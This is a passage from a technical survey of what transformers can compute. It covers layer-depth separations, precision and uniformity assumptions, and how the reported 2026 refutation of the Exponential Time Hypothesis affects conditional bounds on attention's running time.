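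Deployed language models do this kind of lookup all the time, so anyone who uses the theorem to explain why they fail to combine two facts also has to explain why they can look up a single fact.

A second layer removes the obstacle. In the first layer, the last position copies the name "Einstein", and the position of each birthplace copies the name of the person born there. In the second layer, the last position attends to the birthplace labelled "Einstein". *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) notes that a transformer with two layers can also compose two functions.

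Even with one layer, the format of the input can determine whether a small transformer can do a lookup. Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026), in *Indexing*, studied a very simple case where the input is n bits and a number i, and the output is the i-th bit. If i comes last, a small layer can do this for any n. Position k stores the pair (cos k, sin k), and the query is (cos i, sin i). Their dot product is cos(k − i), which is largest at k = i, so the head can focus on the right bit. If i comes first and the answer has to appear at a separate end token, the layer has to grow with n. Hampe, Strobl and colleagues (2025), in *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup*, found that format matters similarly for dictionaries. One small layer is enough if each key shares a position with its value, but not if they occupy neighbouring positions.

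Researchers have proved similar gaps between one and two layers for other tasks. An induction head is a mechanism, common in trained language models, that finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) showed that a single layer can do this only if its size grows in proportion to the length of the text. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) covers depth-first search, which explores a graph by following links as far as they go before backing up. In the table, size means H·d·p, and I leave out constant factors.

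| Task | Size needed with one layer | Size sufficient with two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Induction head on a text of n tokens (Sanford and colleagues) | n | log n |
| Dictionary lookup with keys and values in neighbouring positions and a vocabulary of N (Hampe and colleagues) | N log N | log N |
| Choosing the next point in a depth-first search of N densely linked points (*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*) | N² | N log N |

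Kozachinskiy and colleagues also trained small networks on the version of their task where i comes first. Single-layer softmax networks failed in every run, even with only 8 bits to choose from. Two-layer networks failed in one run out of 40. The bound does not explain the single-layer failures. The networks had a width of 16 and two heads, so at 32 bits per number one layer can deliver 2 × 9 × 32 = 576 bits, far more than the 8 that the task requires. Something else caused the failures, perhaps the training or the limited feed-forward network. Kozachinskiy and colleagues warn that "training failure is not evidence of impossibility".

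### A bound for many layers

Faye's argument does not extend to two layers. By the second layer, the vectors at her tokens may already contain information from Grace's tokens, so she can no longer compute her sums alone. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) shows that a small two-layer transformer can check whether the two halves of its input are identical. To do the same, two people who each hold one half must exchange about as many bits as a half contains, so no short conversation can simulate every small two-layer transformer.

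In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) got around this for models that generate text, where each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. Their paper, which appeared at the theory conference FOCS in 2025, contains the first bound on multi-layer models of this kind that doesn't rely on an unproved conjecture.

The task is a chain of L lookups, where each lookup after the first takes two arguments:

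i₁ = f₁(w₁), i₂ = f₂(w₂, i₁), …, i_L = f_L(w_L, i_{L−1}).

The prompt lists the functions in reverse order of use, followed by the w's. The function used last therefore comes first, and the tokens that describe it cannot attend to anything that leads up to it. Its description is also by far the longest.

The proof works through the network one layer at a time, keeping a large set of possible versions of the functions still to be used. It chooses them so that every version results in exactly the same messages to later positions. After L layers, the set for the last function still contains two versions that give different answers, but the output at the final position is the same whichever one is in the prompt.

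The result is that L layers cannot solve the L-step chain on prompts of n tokens if

H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

The exponent is 1/16^L, so the condition is the same as n ≥ (H·d·p)^(16^L). For layers of GPT-3's size, H·d·p is 96 × 128 × 16 = 196,608.

| Layers | Prompt length at which the theorem applies |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 5 × 10^84 tokens |
| 2 | about 10^1,355 tokens |
| 96, as in GPT-3 | about 10^(2 × 10^116) tokens |

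The exponent in the theorem is looser than necessary. The parameters inside the proof give smaller thresholds, but the threshold for two layers still exceeds 10^700 tokens, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. For 96 layers, the threshold has more than 10^90 digits. Even on inputs that long, a model with 97 layers could solve the 96-step chain with a small network.

Chen and colleagues write that their theorem gives a theoretical justification for the trouble transformers have with multi-step tasks in experiments. The theorem does show that depth can matter far more than width, because one extra layer can replace an enormous increase in the size of the others. But no prompt anyone has given a model is anywhere near long enough for the theorem to apply. The task in the theorem is also harder than following a chain of simple facts, such as finding the employer of the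 sister of a book's author. According to *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), it appears to be an open question whether a bound of this kind holds for such chains.

### Lookup tables

These thresholds matter because a large enough network can store any finite task as a lookup table. One hidden layer is enough, as *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) points out. The layer has one unit for each possible input, and each unit responds only to its own input and holds the right answer in its outgoing weights. For example, there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ × 4 = 262,144 prompts that compose two functions on four items, which makes a small table by current standards. A theorem can therefore only show that networks of a certain size fail once the task reaches some size.

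Lookup tables soon become impractical as inputs grow. With ten items there are 10²¹ possible prompts, so a model that gets them all right must be using some kind of rule. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* combines a table with a rule. Its network has a table for the smallest logical expressions, such as "1 AND 0", and applies it repeatedly to evaluate longer ones. The lookup-table objection therefore shows only that we can't blame a bound for a mistake without knowing the input size at which the bound starts to apply to a network of that size. It doesn't prove that the task is easy or that training would find a solution.

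The composition theorem gives a threshold input size above which its bound applies, but the reported failures occur far below it. The bound holds even if the feed-forward network is an unlimited lookup table, because the bottleneck is in the attention heads that feed it. The circuit argument about permutation tracking gives no threshold, so it cannot show that a failure at twenty moves, or even at twenty thousand, was unavoidable.

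### Nested brackets and unlimited length

In 2020 the computer scientist Michael Hahn proved that transformers with hard attention cannot recognise correctly nested brackets if the input length and nesting depth are both unlimited. Linguists use nested brackets to model sentences like "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased scratched escaped", where readers have to match nouns with their verbs across the clauses in between. Hahn's result therefore seemed to suggest that transformers lack something essential for language, although they were already very good at parsing it.

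Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) noted in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* that people rarely nest clauses in this way more than three deep. They proved that if the nesting never exceeds some depth D, a hard-attention network with D + 1 layers can recognise the strings at any length. Each of the first D layers compares every unmatched bracket with the nearest unmatched bracket on the side where its partner should be, and cancels the innermost pairs. The string ( [ ] ) loses its inner pair in the first layer and its outer pair in the second. A final layer checks that nothing is left over. The network's limit therefore depends on nesting depth rather than text length, and four layers are enough for text nested three deep.

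With ordinary attention, Yao and colleagues needed only two layers to generate such strings for any D. The first layer computes the depth at each position by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far. The second finds the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, which determines the closing bracket that may come next. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a single layer is not enough for nested brackets unless its size grows with the input.

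Yao and colleagues also trained networks on strings of up to 700 tokens, with eight types of bracket nested up to ten deep, and tested them on strings of up to 1,400. Networks with at least two layers were almost perfect at the training lengths. On longer strings, accuracy depended on how each token's position was encoded. It stayed close to perfect when the position was a single number that grew steadily along the string. With either of the two standard encodings, the networks failed to generalise because training had not prepared them for the later positions. An asymptotic bound would also lead you to expect success on short inputs and failure on longer ones, but the encoding caused the failure here, since changing it fixed the problem.

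The linguist Noam Chomsky gave a reason to study unlimited nesting even though nobody produces it. In 1965 he distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in practice, with limited memory and occasional slips. Most people get lost in a sentence with four or five nested clauses, but with pencil and paper they can often work it out without learning any new grammar. On this view, the grammar permits unlimited nesting, and people get lost because their memory is limited.

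Theorems about unlimited inputs can similarly show differences between networks that tests on limited inputs miss. Suppose two networks both handle every string of brackets nested up to ten deep, one by cancelling pairs layer by layer and the other by counting depth. The first needs another layer for each further level of nesting, while the second can keep its two layers and use more precision. Yao and colleagues say their two-layer design can even handle unlimited nesting under some extra conditions, although training may not find it.

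A theorem about unlimited nesting does not explain a mistake on a string three levels deep, which is a matter of performance. Unlike a person, who can use pencil and paper after losing track, a trained transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot add steps within a single pass. To find out whether having too few layers caused the mistake, a researcher has to train the same design with more layers and see whether the failures move to deeper nesting.

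## How much do the results depend on precision and uniformity?

Real models store each number in a set number of bits, usually between 4 and 32, regardless of prompt length. The TC0 bound allows the number of bits to grow with log n. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) lists four assumptions that theorists make about precision: fixed, logarithmic (at most c·log n bits for some constant c), polynomial (at most n^c bits), and unbounded, which means exact arithmetic. What a single pass can compute depends on the precision, the type of attention, and when the network rounds its sums.

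### Rounding and counting

Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps 8 significant binary digits of each number. It can represent every whole number up to 256, but the next one it can represent is 258. Suppose a network counts tokens by adding 1 for each and keeps the running total in bfloat16. When the total reaches 256, adding 1 gives 257, which is halfway between 256 and 258. The standard rule for ties rounds it back to 256, so the count stops there. To count exactly to a million, the network would need 20 significant binary digits.

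The order of the additions also matters. With this rounding, (256 + 1) + 1 is 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) is 258.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, turned this into a theorem. If precision is fixed and the network rounds after every addition, a single pass can compute only functions in AC0. The proof has three steps:

1. With fixed precision, the running total has finitely many possible values, so the sum behaves like a machine with finitely many states.
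2. Rounded addition preserves order. If one total is at least as large as another, it still is after you add the same number to both and round.
3. Repeating the same inputs can therefore push the total up or down until it sticks, but cannot make it go back and forth between two values. A machine that tracks odd and even has to do exactly that. By a 1971 theorem of Robert McNaughton and Seymour Papert, the co-author of *Perceptrons*, AC0 circuits can simulate machines that never cycle in this way.

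In their proofs for logarithmic precision, Merrill and Sabharwal instead add all n numbers exactly and round once at the end, as does Chiang. This difference matters even when precision is fixed. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (Chiang, Cholak and Pillay, 2023) assumes fixed precision, but has the network compute averages exactly before rounding them. Averaging n bits exactly and rounding to the nearest whole number gives 1 when more than half of the bits are 1, which is the function MAJORITY, and MAJORITY is outside AC0. So fixed precision confines a network to AC0 only if the network also rounds during the addition, a condition that Kolaitis and Sengupta leave out of their summary.

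Li and colleagues also showed that the TC0 bound for logarithmic precision still holds with rounding after every addition if the numbers are fixed-point (the binary point never moves). They left the question open for floating-point numbers, which most real models use.

### From fixed to unbounded precision

Some fixed-precision networks cannot even compute everything in AC0. London and Kanade (2025) show this in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* for networks whose vectors have about log n components, just enough to give each position its own label. Circuits of size n^k, for some fixed k, can simulate all of these networks, but AC0 contains functions that need larger circuits. The networks can compute all of AC0 only if the prompt includes polynomially many filler tokens, which let them do more computation in parallel.

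Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, studied fixed-precision softmax networks that have no position encodings and in which each position attends only to earlier ones. They showed that these networks can recognise exactly the sets of strings that a finite-state machine can check without returning to a state it has left. Such a machine can check whether a string contains an *a* with a *b* somewhere after it, but not whether a string ends in *a*, because it would have to return to earlier states as the latest letter switched between *a* and other letters.

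Extra precision adds little to what a hard-attention network can compute in a single pass. Each head copies one vector from one position, so with H heads per layer, a vector after L layers depends on at most (H+1)^L tokens and their positions. About log n bits are enough to describe each token and its position, however many digits the vector has, so a circuit simulating the network can still use lookup tables. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that these networks stay within AC0 at any precision, and that they cannot compute some functions in AC0.

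Averaging attention, where a head averages the positions that tie for the highest score, also gains little from exact arithmetic. Chiang represents every number as a fraction. Adding n fractions can require a common denominator about n times as long, so after L layers the numbers have at most about n^L times as many bits as the position encodings. That length is still polynomial, and TC0 circuits can add, multiply and divide numbers that long.

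Softmax attention uses exponentials, which usually can't be written exactly as fractions, so Chiang proves his bound for it only up to polynomial precision. He also proves the bound for networks defined with real numbers, if their output is always at least 2^(−n^c) away from the threshold between yes and no, for some constant c.

In 2019 Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation a computer can. Merrill and Sabharwal object that the proof assumes infinite precision. But the proof also allows unlimited intermediate steps, which matter more than the precision. Without those steps, averaging attention stays inside TC0 even with exact arithmetic. With them, softmax transformers are Turing-complete at logarithmic precision, according to a 2026 proof cited by Kolaitis and Sengupta.

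| Precision | Attention | What the network can compute | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Softmax | Far less than AC0 | No position encodings | Li and Cotterell |
| Fixed | Softmax | Less than AC0 | Vectors of about log n components; rounding after every addition | London and Kanade |
| Fixed | Softmax | Exactly AC0 | Vectors may grow polynomially with n; rounding after every addition | Li and colleagues |
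| Fixed | Softmax | Part of TC0, including MAJORITY | Exact averages, then rounding | *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* |
| Logarithmic | Averaging or softmax | At most TC0 | Exact sums, then rounding | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Polynomial | Softmax | At most TC0 | Exact sums, then rounding | Chiang |
| Unbounded | Hard | Less than AC0 | None on the number of bits | Kolaitis and Sengupta |
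| Unbounded | Averaging | At most TC0 | Weights are fractions; no layer normalisation | Chiang |
| Unbounded | Averaging | Anything computable | Unlimited written steps | Pérez and colleagues |

### Which assumption fits a deployed model?

A number format can have too few significant digits to count exactly, or too small a range to spread attention over many tokens. A head that attends equally to n tokens gives each a weight of 1/n. If 1/n is too small for the format, every weight rounds to zero and the head passes on no information from the tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal calculated the context length at which this happens for three formats. The float32 entry in the last column follows from that format's range, which is at least as wide as bfloat16's.

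| Format | Significant bits | Counts exactly up to | Can attend equally to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit float | 4 | 16 | 2,048 tokens |
| float16 | 11 | 2,048 | 67 million tokens |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 256 | about 10^40 tokens |
| float32 | 24 | 16.8 million | at least 10^40 tokens |

Language model hardware typically multiplies numbers in bfloat16 or a smaller format but adds the products in float32. A simple count over a million tokens is therefore exact, and rounding happens only when the network stores the result. The convention of exact sums followed by rounding describes this hardware well for contexts of this length.

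Whether the answer survives the final rounding depends on how the network represents the problem. In a prompt with 500,001 ones and 500,000 zeros, the average of the bits is about 0.5000005, which bfloat16 stores as 0.5, so the majority is lost. If the network instead counts each 1 as +1 and each 0 as −1, the sum is 1 and the average is about 0.000001. Bfloat16 can store this with an error of less than one per cent, because floating-point numbers are densely packed near zero, and the sign gives the right answer. PARITY is harder to preserve because it depends on the last digit of the count. To keep that digit, the network would have to split the count across several components before rounding.

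A whole vector can also hold more than the precision of each number suggests. The TC0 proof limits an entire vector, not just each number in it, to c·log n bits. A GPT-3 vector has 12,288 components, or 196,608 bits at 16 bits each. A full GPT-3 prompt contains about 32,000 bits, so six of them would fit in one vector. With the same vocabulary, a prompt longer than about 12,600 tokens would no longer fit. The description of a network that has to spread its input over many small vectors is therefore accurate for a million-token context but not for GPT-3.

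Li and colleagues regard 16 or 32 bits as a constant, since hardware doesn't add bits for longer prompts. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, count float32 as logarithmic precision, because log₂ of 100,000 tokens is about 17. Both descriptions can apply to the same hardware. Fixed precision is the better assumption for studying what happens as contexts grow without limit and number formats stay the same, but logarithmic precision is usually better for the context lengths people use today. For example, the fixed-precision logic in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* cannot express the rule "some number of a's followed by the same number of b's", but Merrill and Sabharwal point out that trained transformers have learned a harder version with three letters.

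### Experiments that vary the precision

Feng and colleagues tested how precision affects arithmetic. They first proved that a network with fixed precision and a fixed number of layers needs more than polynomial size to multiply two n-digit numbers or to add up a long list of numbers. The proof relies on MAJORITY, since adding up a list of ones and zeros means counting the ones. With logarithmic precision, a network of constant size can add up the list, and vectors with about n² components are enough for multiplication. Adding two numbers is feasible at either precision.

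They then trained transformers with three and five layers from scratch, in float32 and in bfloat16. Each network trained on 51.2 million examples and had to get every digit right on 50,000 test problems.

- *Adding two numbers:* both formats stayed above 94% accuracy up to 32 digits.
- *Adding three binary numbers:* float32 was nearly perfect throughout, while accuracy in bfloat16 fell markedly between 7 and 10 digits.
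- *Multiplying two numbers:* accuracy in bfloat16 dropped sharply at 13 binary digits. In decimal it dropped at 3 digits with three layers and at 4 digits with five.

These results show that precision affects how well small transformers do arithmetic, but the theorem doesn't explain the second result. The theorem concerns lists that keep getting longer, and the list in that test always had three numbers. Adding three numbers is in AC0, because a circuit can first reduce them to two numbers with the same total by handling every column at once. Li and colleagues' result therefore implies that a fixed-precision network with enough layers and long enough vectors can add three numbers of any length.

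The networks may have learned a method that needs more precision than the task requires. The sum of three 8-digit binary numbers can have 10 digits, and bfloat16 keeps only 8, so a network that held the whole sum in one component would lose accuracy at about this length. Looking for the sum inside the trained networks would test this guess.

Lower precision can also interfere with training. If a weight is stored in bfloat16, rounding cancels any update smaller than about 1/512 of the weight's value. An experimenter could separate this effect from precision's effect on what the network can compute by keeping the weights in float32 during training and varying only the precision of the intermediate numbers.

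Multiplication is a closer match to the theorem, since its difficulty grows with the number of digits. But the theorem gives no threshold size. When you multiply two 13-digit binary numbers by hand, each column has at most 13 ones to add, plus a smaller carry, and bfloat16 can represent every integer up to 256 exactly.

Feng and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, in its original bfloat16 format and in a 4-bit version. Accuracy on sums of three numbers fell by nearly 20% in the 4-bit version as the numbers got longer. Fine-tuning the 4-bit model on arithmetic didn't always bring it up to the level of the original. However, the theorem is about the precision of the intermediate numbers, and the compression method they used, AWQ, reduces the precision of only the weights. Rounding the weights of a finished model can damage anything it has learned, so this test provides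 little evidence about the bound.

Li and Cotterell's experiments have the opposite problem, because the failures match the theory at lengths where precision should not yet matter. They trained transformers without position encodings on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500, with five random seeds and three learning rates for each task. At least one run scored 100% on each of the five tasks inside their class, but no run did on any of the seven tasks outside it. The best score on PARITY was 52.1%, and the best on recognising strings by their last symbol was 64.8%. The LSTM, an older recurrent design, reached 100% on every task, so the training data were sufficient.

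Li and Cotterell take this as strong support for their theory. But the networks used float32, and they note that every test string was short enough for a head to attend evenly across it. The limit that defines fixed precision in their proof was therefore never reached, and they acknowledge that less restrictive theories don't rule out some of the tasks the networks failed. The missing position encodings or the training process may have caused the failures. To test the role of precision, they would have to train the same networks in several number formats and see whether the failures change.

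### Answers hidden in the position encodings

Uniformity requires that a simple procedure generate the circuits, which rules out wiring in answers to the halting problem. But a transformer's position encodings can hold those answers. If one component of the encoding for position n records whether program n halts, a network given a string of n ones can read the answer from the last token. It then solves an undecidable problem with a single layer and the same weights at every length.

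Merrill and Sabharwal study a related kind of network they call an advice transformer, which receives its input along with a string that depends only on the input's length. If the string describes the right circuit for that length, the network can evaluate the circuit and so solve any problem in non-uniform TC0, including some undecidable ones.

A bound on uniform circuits therefore does not apply to networks whose weights or position encodings carry information of this kind. The proofs exclude these networks by requiring that a simple calculation produce the encodings. The usual formulas, based on sines and cosines of the position, meet this requirement, but a freely chosen table of encodings does not.

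Theorists use two main definitions of "simple procedure". In a logspace-uniform family, a program that receives n prints the entire circuit for inputs of length n, using working memory proportional to log n. This is enough for a few counters that track its place in the circuit. DLOGTIME uniformity is stricter because the program has to answer questions about individual gates, such as "is gate 5,000 an AND gate, and does it feed gate 9,000?", in time proportional to log n, which is roughly the time it takes to read the gate numbers.

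The choice affects some impossibility results more than others:

- *PARITY and MAJORITY* are outside AC0 even without uniformity, so hidden information about the length doesn't help a network that AC0 circuits can simulate.
- *Permutation tracking* stays out of reach of non-uniform TC0 if one assumes that the non-uniform versions of TC0 and NC1 differ. Li and colleagues prove their version of the bound for networks that may have entirely different weights at each length.
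- *The permanent* is the most sensitive case. The unconditional proof needs DLOGTIME uniformity, and with logspace uniformity the result depends on a conjecture.

London and Kanade let the weights and encodings change with n, but only if a logspace program can calculate them. They needed this flexibility because, at fixed precision, vectors must get longer as n grows to give every position its own label. They also argue that it reflects practice. When Meta went from Llama 2 to Llama 3, it doubled the vector length of its largest model and raised the context limit from 4,096 to 128,000 tokens.

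### What uniformity means for one model

A trained model with a context limit is a single finite circuit if shorter prompts are padded to the maximum length. Uniformity is a property of infinite families of circuits, and any one circuit belongs to both uniform and non-uniform families. A uniform family can include the model because the program that generates the family can contain the whole model as a special case for one length. So GPT-3 by itself is neither uniform nor non-uniform.

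GPT-3's position encodings could hold a separate yes-or-no answer for every possible input length. The model learned these encodings from data, as a table of 2,048 positions with 12,288 numbers each, or about 25 million numbers, and one answer per length would take up only 2,048 bits. However, nothing in ordinary training would lead a model to store answers to the halting problem.

Uniformity makes more sense as a property of a design. If a model calculates its position encodings from a formula, you can run the same weights on longer inputs, and the theorems describe what happens if precision grows slowly with input length. If developers train a new model for each context limit, training is the procedure that generates the family of models. Training uses far more computation than logspace or DLOGTIME uniformity allows, so theorems that require either condition don't automatically cover that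 family.

Li and colleagues call the question of whether non-uniform transformers are realistic "kind of ill-defined", because nobody has scaled inputs to arbitrary lengths. They do conclude that, in practice, a model that relies on a learned table of positions cannot be expected to work on inputs longer than those it was trained on. This fits the earlier experiments with nested brackets.

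## Which unproved conjectures do the bounds rest on?

Some bounds on neural networks hold only if an unproved conjecture in complexity theory is true. In October and November 2026, AI systems settled several of the field's best-known conjectures. One of these, the usual basis for the claim that attention needs quadratic time, turned out to be false.

| Bound | Unproved premise | Status of the premise |
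|---|---|---|
| Small attention layers cannot compose functions on large domains | None | – |
| AC0 circuits, and networks they can simulate, cannot compute parity | None | – |
| A single pass cannot compute the permanent | None | – |
| A single pass cannot track five objects | TC0 ≠ NC1 | Open |
| A single pass cannot decide reachability along one-way links | L ≠ NL | Open |
| A single pass cannot decide satisfiability | P ≠ NP | Open |
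| No algorithm computes attention in truly subquadratic time | Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis | False |
| The same | Orthogonal vectors conjecture | Open |

L ≠ NL and P ≠ NP are stronger assumptions than the bounds in their rows require. The satisfiability bound requires only TC0 ≠ NP, so it would hold even if P = NP, as long as TC0 were smaller than both.

### The circuit classes

The problem-list entry *TC0 wires* listed whether TC0 equals NC1 as an open question in August 2026. Proving that they differ requires showing that constant-depth threshold circuits need more than polynomial size for some problem in NC1. Known lower bounds are far weaker. In 1997 Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved that a threshold circuit of depth d needs about n^(1 + 2.41^(−d)) wires, or connections between gates, to compute the parity of n bits. For a million bits at depth 10, this bound is only about 0.2%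 more than one wire per bit.

A proof may still be closer than this figure suggests. Chen and Tell showed in 2019 that TC0 and NC1 differ if a bound of the same form holds for NC1-complete functions with every constant above 1 in place of 2.41. But the usual methods for proving circuit bounds would also break certain cryptographic functions that TC0 circuits can compute. If those functions are secure, a proof will need a different method.

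On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI published computer-checked proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. VP contains the families of polynomials that small circuits of addition and multiplication gates can compute. The permanent belongs to the larger class VNP. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n-by-n matrix takes at least 2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)) of these gates for some constant c, a number that grows faster than any polynomial in n.

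The theorem does not separate any of the Boolean classes in the table. An algebraic circuit has to produce the right polynomial, while a Boolean circuit only has to give the right answer on inputs of zeros and ones, where x² equals x. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the theorem does not imply even the closest Boolean statement, and that theorists still lack a technique for separating the traditional classes. The theorem also does not apply directly to transformers, which round numbers and take exponentials.

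The theorist Scott Aaronson writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the October results on satisfiability, then raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP.

### From satisfiability to attention

The bounds on attention's running time rest on a conjecture about the k-SAT problem. A k-SAT formula is a list of clauses. Each clause, such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false or x₅ is true", lists up to k conditions and requires at least one of them to hold. The problem is to decide whether some setting of the n true/false variables satisfies every clause. Trying all the settings takes about 2^n steps.

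Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. Under ETH, for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of variables. Under the strong form, SETH, for every ε > 0 there is a k for which k-SAT cannot be solved in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. SETH therefore implies that, for long enough clauses, no algorithm is much faster than trying every assignment.

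The orthogonal vectors problem provides the link to attention. Given two lists of n vectors of zeros and ones, the problem is to decide whether some vector from the first list and some vector from the second have no position where both contain a 1. Comparing all pairs takes about n² steps. A truly subquadratic algorithm would take n^(2−ε) steps for some fixed ε > 0, so an algorithm that takes n²/100 steps doesn't count.

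1. *From satisfiability to vectors.* Split a formula's N variables into two halves, each with 2^(N/2) settings. For each setting of a half, write down a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the setting already satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. Two vectors are orthogonal exactly when their settings together satisfy every clause. Here n = 2^(N/2), so an algorithm that finds orthogonal vectors in n^1.9 steps would decide satisfiability in about 2^(0.95N) steps, which SETH forbids.
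2. *From vectors to attention.* Use each vector a_i from the first list, multiplied by −2 ln n, as a query, and each vector b_j from the second as a key. The exponential score is 1 if the two are orthogonal and at most 1/n² otherwise. Add one more key made of zeros, which always scores 1. Give it the value 0 and give every other key the value 1. The output for a_i is then S/(S + 1), where S is the total score of the second list. If a_i has an orthogonal partner, the output is at least 1/2. If not, it is below 1/n. A fast algorithm for attention, even a rough one, would therefore find orthogonal vectors fast.

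*On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) uses reductions of this kind to show that, if SETH is true, attention takes quadratic time even when an approximate answer is enough.

*Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) shows that how quickly attention can be approximated depends on the size of the entries in the queries and keys. For n tokens and vectors of dimension proportional to log n, an algorithm can approximate attention in nearly linear time if the entries grow more slowly than √log n. Once the entries reach the order of √log n, no truly subquadratic algorithm can approximate it unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is false.

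In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, Alman and Yu (2024) studied designs that replace attention. They showed that a transformer can find the most similar pair of documents in a collection. They also showed that, under an assumption of the same kind, no model that runs in truly subquadratic time can do this.

### The refutation of October 2026

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved ETH false. The next day, Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, generating 14 million tokens without human input. Both companies formalised their results in the proof checker Lean.

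For every fixed k, OpenAI's algorithm counts the satisfying settings of a k-SAT formula in about 2^(C·n·log log n/√log n) steps, where C is a constant, ignoring polynomial factors. Because log log n/√log n tends to zero, for every c > 0 the algorithm takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough. This refutes ETH and therefore also SETH, which implies ETH. Simpler proofs soon followed, including an elementary 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

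*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of the method. Each clause scores 1 if a setting of the variables satisfies it and 0 if not. Multiplying the scores for each setting and adding up the products over all settings gives the number of satisfying settings. If the clauses fell into groups with no variables in common, you could count each group separately and multiply the results, which is far quicker. Hard formulas don't split like this, so the algorithm changes the formula gradually until it splits.

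Their example has two clauses, "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃", and five of the eight settings satisfy both. Replacing x₂ in the second clause with (1 − T)·x₂ + T·x₃ changes the total to 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause contains only x₃, so the two clauses share no variables and can be counted separately. The first has three satisfying settings and the second has one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. Because the total is linear in T, its value of 3 and slope of −2 at T = 1 are enough to recover the original count of 5 at T = 0.

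For large formulas the total is a polynomial of higher degree, and the algorithm needs its values and derivatives at several points where the formula nearly splits into groups. The derivatives take a lot of computation. Most of OpenAI's construction is designed to keep that computation, the groups and the remaining links between them small at the same time. OpenAI's best bound comes from a related method that combines tables of numbers along a network.

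### No change at any usable size

Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large a formula must be before the algorithm helps, which OpenAI's paper does not state. The version with the best bound only does exhaustive search unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. For the version in the main text, the figure is 2^(10^10) variables.

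Dias and Lima found that, if the number of clauses per variable stays bounded, the proof guarantees a running time below 2^n only when the total number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. The two results are compatible, because an algorithm can stop being an exhaustive search at sizes far smaller than those at which its proof guarantees any gain.

Better constants would not help much for formulas of ordinary size. Even if C were 1, the general bound for a formula with a million variables would be about 2^(0.71n). An algorithm from 1985, which Cook (2026) mentions in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, already solves 3-SAT slightly faster, in about 1.618^n, or 2^(0.69n), steps.

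The refutation therefore disproved a statement about all input lengths but did not speed up any feasible computation. ETH, too, was always compatible with fast solutions at practical sizes, because its constant c could be tiny.

### What remains of the attention bounds

Every bound conditioned on ETH or SETH has lost its premise, but this doesn't make the bounds false, as Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The reduction from satisfiability to orthogonal vectors shows that a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would give a fast algorithm for satisfiability, but not the converse.

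The orthogonal vectors conjecture is that, for every ε > 0, there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves the problem in n^(2−ε) steps for vectors of length c·log n. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) reports that the conjecture was still open in November 2026. The best known algorithm takes n^(2 − 1/O(log c)) steps, which gets closer to n² as the vectors get longer. The second reduction above starts from orthogonal vectors, so the basic claim that attention needs quadratic time still holds if this conjecture is true.

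The conjecture has less support than it used to. SETH, which implies it, is false. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refuted another assumption, which had implied hardness for longer vectors.

Several possible replacements are still open:

- *Clauses of any length.* OpenAI's algorithm requires a fixed clause length. An older hypothesis says that no algorithm decides satisfiability in 2^((1−ε)n) steps, times a polynomial in the number of clauses, when clauses can be arbitrarily long. If it is true, step 1 shows that no algorithm for orthogonal vectors takes n^(2−ε) steps times a polynomial in the vectors' length.
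- *Clauses of logarithmic length.* Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, derives similar hardness from a new hypothesis about a special family of formulas whose clauses grow slowly with the number of variables.
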